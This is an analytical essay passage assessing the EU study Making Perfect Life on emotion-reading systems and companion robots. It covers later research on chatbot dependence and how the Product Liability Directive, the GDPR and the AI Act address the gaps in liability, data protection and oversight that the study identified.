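One developer of emotion-reading systems told the ITAS team that they would "read minds" only in the sense of producing "a crude, impoverished representation of the mind". The meaning of a facial expression varies with culture and from person to person. The authors cite the neuroscientist Martha Farah, who found that the public tends to think brain scans are more accurate and objective than they are, and they expected people to overrate measurements of the body and face in the same way. Employers can do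 more damage with a crude guess if they mistake it for a fact.

Persuasive computing tries to influence people as well as read them. *Making Perfect Life* follows the psychologist B. J. Fogg in counting a computer as persuasive only if the people who create, distribute or adopt it intend to influence behaviour, since computers have no intentions of their own. Its example is *America's Army*, a video game the US Army set up to attract young recruits. It also describes a hypothetical insurer that uses health data to offer lower premiums to people who change their habits.

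The definition usefully points to people who can be held to account, but it leaves out influence that nobody intended. A game that a company designed only to keep players interested may still learn to exploit their loneliness. One expert was also too confident in predicting that people would probably reject anything they saw as a mechanism for controlling their behaviour. People can only reject what they notice, and the designers wanted these systems to be unobtrusive.

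The authors thought some kinds of influence and dependence were compatible with autonomy. One workshop participant listed several rights that autonomy includes, among them a right to depend on something voluntarily and a right to ignore advice, even against one's own interests. On this view, an older woman who chooses to let a system run her home is exercising her autonomy, and she loses it if the system won't let her change her mind. The authors therefore wanted machines to ask permission before helping, or to let the user control how much they help.

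### Companions

The EU's Companions project had the more ambitious aim of building machines with which people would form long-term relationships. Van Est and colleagues note that people already form bonds with pets and even cars, so attachment to a machine is not strange in itself. They worried most about people who might not understand that a companion is a machine, such as young children and older people with dementia. They suggested that informed consent might have a central role. Consent is hard to apply here, because the people who most need protection are the least able to give it.

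They also worried that heavy use might become a kind of addiction, and that a robot pet in a nursing home might hide that a family or society had handed over its duty of care to a machine. The public seems to have shared the second concern. In two focus groups run by ETICA, an EU project on the ethics of new information technology, people worried most about losing human contact and becoming lonely.

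The authors also thought affective computing might help in teaching and in therapy, for example for autism, and could make games more engaging. It might also improve older people's quality of life, though they qualified this as "subjectively felt".

Whitby, who had raised the question of simulated abuse of human-like robots, thought there might be a moral duty to protect some users, such as children and people with certain psychiatric disorders, from what these robots make possible. He rejected the argument that society should accept simulated violence against robots because it already accepts violence in computer games. He preferred clear guidance in professional codes, and perhaps eventually laws on the public use of such robots. The ITAS team held that limits should depend on the consequences for living beings. By that principle, the case for restricting simulated abuse depends on whether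 acting it out makes people more likely to harm others, and the authors offer no evidence either way.

Böhle returned to companions in 2014, when he and his ITAS colleague Kolja Bopp published a "vision assessment", an examination of what the field promised, in ITAS's *Special Issue of STI-Studies 1/2014 on "Social Robots and Artificial Companions"*. Krüger, Wahl and Frommer, in *es is komisch es is keen mensch* (dialect for "it's odd, it's not a human"), cite Böhle and Bopp for the idea that companions offer monitoring, personal assistance or partner-like company. Rogge says the pair also showed that researchers in the field struggled to agree on what a companion was.

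Companionship is the most troubling of these services, because conversation with the machine becomes an end in itself. But a machine companion can also connect lonely people with others. Böhle's *Soziale Roboter für den Alltag*, a report on a conference in February 2014, says the exhibit that attracted the most interest was Telenoid, a human-like robot through which one person talks to another. Böhle likened it to a telephone receiver in human form.

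Rogge proposes defining a companion as a technology that adapts to the user and engages them emotionally so that the interaction continues or resumes later. By this definition, a companion that people found easy to stop using would be a poor one, so the dependence that worried the ITAS team is hard to dismiss as a misuse of the technology.

Recent evidence on chatbots does not support the greatest hopes or fears about them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with a control group who played word games. Both groups kept to their task on more than six days a week. The study found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on the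 study's scale) and after two weeks. This could mean that the chatbot encouraged people to seek company, or that it left them wanting something it could not provide. Three weeks of short daily sessions are also weak evidence about the effects on someone who has relied on a chatbot for years.

Studies of people who chose to use such chatbots find stronger effects, both good and bad. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), many users of the companion app Replika said it gave them friendship and support, while some became strongly dependent and found it hard to stop. One study identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. Because these people were not randomly assigned to a chatbot, the studies cannot show how much of this the app caused. They do show that loneliness and dependence need to be measured separately, as OpenAI and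 MIT did in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), because the satisfied dependents would look like a success in a trial that measured only loneliness.

The OpenAI–MIT paper *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites work in which people dependent on Replika often saw it as having needs and emotions that they had to look after. For them, its emotions were no longer only "as if", whatever the experts thought about machine feelings. Users also reported intense loss when the company changed its policies or software in ways that altered or ended the relationship. The ITAS team had stressed the unequal power of organisations and individuals mainly in relation to data, but here the company also controlled the companion itself.

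### AI's most widespread research topic

The summary that opens the case-study chapter says biocybernetic adaptation deserves attention because "it is expected to become" the most widespread research topic in AI. The main text traces this expectation to a single source, Pantic and colleagues, who had called it "likely". Their paper also seems to have been about machine analysis of human behaviour in general, a much larger subject than systems that adapt to a user's bodily state.

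The forecast was wrong, as by 2026 large language models and the agents built on them dominated AI research, and biocybernetic adaptation was a specialised topic. One of the engineers who answered the team's questionnaire gave better advice, warning against repeating AI's history of inflated expectations and promising only that the basics of detecting and roughly classifying physiological states were achievable in the short term.

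Chatbots now respond to the moods of a vast number of people, but mostly without the bodily data that the study's definition requires, so they do little to rescue the forecast. A user who types "I can't sleep and I miss my wife" reveals more than a pulse sensor could detect. Because people could grow attached to a companion that didn't measure their bodies, the team's concerns about attachment and dependence became practical problems sooner than its account of the technology would suggest.

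## Which gaps in European regulation did they find, and have these been closed?

Böhle and his co-authors found three main gaps. It was unclear who should pay when a learning robot did harm. Data protection law had not kept up with networks of sensors. And the Commission department that funded much of the research had nobody responsible for considering the ethics of that research. The EU has since closed most of the first gap and part of the second. It has also created an AI office, but its job differs from the one the ITAS team had in mind.

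### Who pays for what a robot has learned?

Suppose a care robot that has learned its way around a house knocks a visitor down the stairs. Neither the manufacturer nor the owner, who is not a robot expert, could have predicted the robot's movement. Matthias called this a responsibility gap because it seems unfair to hold either responsible.

In the Monitoring Report, van Est and colleagues mention that manufacturers could limit their liability to settings they designed the robot for. They would then have to warn customers against using it in untested settings, even though the main attraction of a robot that learns is that it can cope with them.

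The ITAS team took its own proposal from a 2001 study of robotics by Thomas Christaller and colleagues, including Decker. They wanted people to be able to tell learning robots from other robots, since learning affects how manufacturer and owner share liability. They also wanted the learning process to be transparent to the owner and third parties, and suggested a "non-manipulable black box" to record the main results of learning or the robot's sensory input.

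The team then raised a serious objection to this proposal. Before an owner can approve what a robot is about to learn, the robot has to explain it, for example as the rule "if the patient is asleep, leave the tray by the door". Unlike an expert system, a neural network has no such rules.

This objection weakens the case for transparency much more than the case for the recorder. A log of the robot's sensor readings and movements could show that it detected the visitor and kept going, which may be all a court needs to know. Language models can now write a plausible explanation of why it kept going, but that explanation may not match the calculation that moved the robot.

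The team's experts disagreed about the law. One called the question too futuristic to answer, and another thought existing legal frameworks could deal with every foreseeable problem. Most wanted a mixture of careful engineering and new rules. Four compared the robot with a child or an animal, and one of these added that companies would be responsible for their systems even if these had some autonomy. Another expert called holding the machine itself responsible "nonsense".

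The comparison with animals is helpful because the law in many countries makes a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the owner could not have foreseen it. Such a law can make someone pay without deciding who is to blame, so a victim can be compensated even when nobody is morally responsible. But the comparison is a poor guide to who should pay for a robot, since companies design robots and nobody designs a dog in that way.

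### The new liability rules

The EU has put most of the burden on the manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires an injured person to prove the damage, a defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The EU had imposed liability without fault for defective products since 1985, which supports the expert who thought existing law was enough. But the 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product, and it excused manufacturers for defects that had probably arisen after the sale, such as a fault a robot learned in someone's home.

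The new directive deals with both problems. Software counts as a product, and a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. Manufacturers can still argue that a defect arose later, but not if it lies in software they still control, which includes having the ability to send the robot updates. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

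Victims also get help proving their claims. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely can also benefit from a presumption, which the manufacturer may rebut.

Some of the gap remains. If a robot causes an accident but is as safe as people are entitled to expect, the victim gets no compensation under the directive. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is worryingly close to the problem Matthias started from, the unpredictability of learning machines, and courts will have to decide how far it protects their makers.

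The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the old rules. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the cutoff from 9 to 8 December. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to adapt their own laws.

### What happened to the recorder?

The idea of a black box came up again in a European Parliament committee report, which, according to Parliament's summary, suggested that advanced robots should have one containing data on every transaction they carry out. The report led to *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution that asked the Commission to propose legislation on robots. Parliament adopted it on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.

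The Commission never proposed a general law on robots. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, for instance against a business that had used an AI system carelessly. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still depend mostly on national law.

The closest equivalent to the recorder is a logging requirement in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, from 2024. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The requirement applies only to high-risk systems and does not include the explanation that the ITAS team considered so difficult to produce. The Act also does not require a label that distinguishes learning robots from others.

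These duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems. The date is August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Data from the body

The team found a second gap in the protection of data that machines gather about people. Böhle and his co-authors thought the law protected patients' data well enough as long as health professionals were in charge. They worried about the same kind of data in homes and games, where relatives, carers and companies might have access to it. Straeubig, the game designer at the Karlsruhe workshop, gave an example from games that did not yet measure the body. The gaming platform Steam claimed that it owned information such as players' chat and performance, and could use it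 without further notice or payment.

The main European law was the Data Protection Directive of 1995. In the Final Report, van Est and colleagues explain that lawmakers wrote it for a time when a few identifiable organisations held personal data. A house full of sensors may involve many operators in several countries, so it is hard to say who must limit data collection or correct an error. The directive also required data to be accurate. A pulse reading can meet that standard fairly easily, but a stored judgement that someone copes badly with stress may rest on a disputable interpretation.

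The case-study chapter makes three recommendations, two of which concern data. The first is to revise data protection law and develop a "fair information framework" for networks. The team never defined this framework precisely, but wanted rules that could handle many devices and operators and guarantee a basic level of fair treatment. It also suggested model contracts between users and service providers, and perhaps a licence that would require companies to solve privacy and security problems before launching a product.

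The second recommendation is to build privacy, transparency and user control into the design of systems. The experts disagreed about how much control was realistic. A specialist in privacy technology said that a system that collected and interpreted people's bodily data without their knowledge was "poorly designed technology". Others doubted that even experts could fully control a computer, and a system that is meant to disappear into the background can't keep asking for permission. Making Perfect Life nevertheless concludes that no machine should help without the user's permission or control. It leaves some awkward details open, such as whether an insurer could charge more if someone switched the system off.

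The chapter is a weak guide to the law of its time. It lists a 1997 telecommunications directive among the relevant rules, although a 2002 directive on the same list had replaced it. Its section on regulation also leaves out the reform the Commission proposed in January 2012, eleven months before the Final Report appeared.

That reform became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires organisations to build data protection into their systems and use protective settings by default, much as the second recommendation proposed. But this duty falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data, and the preamble merely encourages manufacturers to design their products accordingly. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so a daughter who checks her father's movements on her phone may not be covered, though the company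 that runs the sensors is.

The GDPR kept most of the 1995 principles, including accuracy and limits on the purposes for which organisations may use data. The EU strengthened, rather than replaced, the system that the ITAS team had called unsuitable. The chapter does not describe a fair information framework clearly enough to tell whether this closes the gap.

### Emotions, manipulation and disclosure

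The AI Act deals more directly with systems that infer people's emotions. Since February 2025 it has banned them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban addresses much of the team's worry about employers, and its question of whether teachers should see data on their pupils' emotional states. An on-screen teacher that monitors a pupil's face for boredom would probably be illegal in a European school.

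Elsewhere, the Act mostly treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which is legal under conditions that include human oversight. But it defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, so a chatbot that infers loneliness from typed words falls outside the definition. A system that detects tired drivers is also excluded, because the preamble classes fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. Like the ITAS team, lawmakers concentrated on signals from the body, so the Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover the text-based companions that became common first.

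The ban on manipulation covers some of what remains. It applies to techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and to the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or social situation, but only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be unintended, so the ban is broader in this respect than the team's definition of persuasive computing, which required intent. The threshold of significant harm is still hard to apply to a companion that makes someone slightly more dependent every week.

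The Act also addresses the team's fear that people would not know whether they were dealing with a human. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Mills confirms that the amendments did not postpone this duty. Under this rule, the artificial adviser in the CyberEmotions project could no longer pose as an ordinary participant in an online discussion. Users of emotion recognition systems must also inform the people exposed to them, with an exception for some police work.

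The 2026 amendments also extended the restrictions on harmful uses to AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate deepfakes made without consent, and simplified the duties of smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels has mainly gained time. But for people whose emotions a lawful AI system reads, another 16 months without the high-risk safeguards is a real loss. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the Act to take full effect.

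### Who keeps watch?

In the brief accompanying the Final Report, van Est and colleagues again criticised the Commission's information technology department for paying too little attention to ethics. The Monitoring Report gives a possible reason, quoting the researcher Richard Rosenberg's observation that biologists have to justify work such as cloning, whereas people take the benefits of intelligent machines for granted.

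This neglect was only partial, since the EU had paid for ETICA and for ETHICBOTS, a project on the ethics of robots, software agents and human enhancement. In 2007, ETHICBOTS found that many existing legal rules could apply to robots and software agents, although none dealt explicitly with autonomous ones. Good research on ethics existed, but the department had no permanent unit responsible for using it.

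The case-study chapter's third recommendation was a body to monitor developments, give early warning of ethical, legal and social problems, and encourage debate among experts and the public. The idea came from ETICA, which had called for an observatory. In 2017 the Parliament went further and called for a European agency to follow robotics and AI, according to *EU Commission must create a legal framework* (2017), a press release from Greens/EFA, one of the Parliament's political groups.

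The Commission instead set up the European AI Office in 2024, inside the successor to the department that the study had criticised. That department now has a permanent staff for governing AI, but it also promotes the technology, so the office is less independent than a separate agency would be. The office's powers are much stronger than those of an observatory. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as large language models, begin on 2 August 2026.

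The AI Act also provides for a board of member states, an advisory forum and a scientific panel that can alert the office to serious risks from general-purpose models. The panel comes closest to the early warning that the team wanted. But none of these bodies has the main task of raising questions such as whether nursing homes should give robot pets to people with dementia, and leading a public debate about them, so this part of the third gap is still open.

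### Wait, investigate or rewrite

The Final Report sets out three options for dealing with the gaps. Politicians should first ask how closely a new practice resembles the one lawmakers wrote the existing rules for. If the two are similar, they can wait and see. If the resemblance is doubtful, they should monitor the practice, investigate whether the rules still work and encourage debate. If the practice is clearly different and likely to have large effects soon, they should start revising the rules, or write new ones where none exist.

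For data protection, the test was whether current and near-future information technology resembled that of the 1990s. Van Est and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of the ITAS team's answer. In their section on biocybernetic adaptation, they place the team under the second option, investigation and debate, but also write that it wanted to start working towards a new framework. A few pages later, they write that the team wanted the law revised, which is the third option. The later account fits the chapter better, since the chapter's first recommendation was revision. For automatic surveillance, the team chose debate as a first step, to be followed by rules on how far such systems may act without human supervision.

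The scheme is useful because it makes politicians state the assumption behind doing nothing. But similarity alone can't decide the matter. The editors accept that if politicians came to see privacy as a thing of the past, they would probably wait and see, however new the technology was. One developer the team consulted came close to this view, saying that teenagers did not think about data protection and that there were no urgent concerns.

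The editors summed up their advice as a move from bioethics, by which they meant research and public debate about new technology, to "biopolitics", the continuing political work of keeping regulation in step with it. Others often use the second word, after the philosopher Michel Foucault, for the state's power over the life of its population. The editors wanted politicians to learn from bodies with experience of regulating under uncertainty, such as the European Medicines Agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and to show the public where regulation was failing.

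### Did the study influence the law?

A law may resemble an earlier proposal without having been influenced by it. The Commission proposed the GDPR before the Final Report came out, and many others were asking for privacy by design. A black box is an obvious idea to borrow from aviation, and Christaller and colleagues had suggested one for robots a decade before the ITAS team did. The GDPR, the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive do not cite Making Perfect Life. The preamble to the Parliament's 2017 resolution names a different STOA study, on the ethics of cyber-physical systems.

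If the study influenced later policy, it most likely did so through its editors' work for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Van Est and Stemerding co-wrote a 2014 Rathenau report on converging technologies for the Council's Committee on Bioethics, and Van Est co-wrote *Human Rights in the Robot Age* (2017) for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly. In April 2017 the Assembly adopted a recommendation on technological convergence, which proposed that older and disabled people should be able to choose contact with a human being over a robot. This closely resembles the ITAS team's concerns about care, but shared authors and similar concerns are only circumstantial evidence that the Assembly drew on the earlier study.
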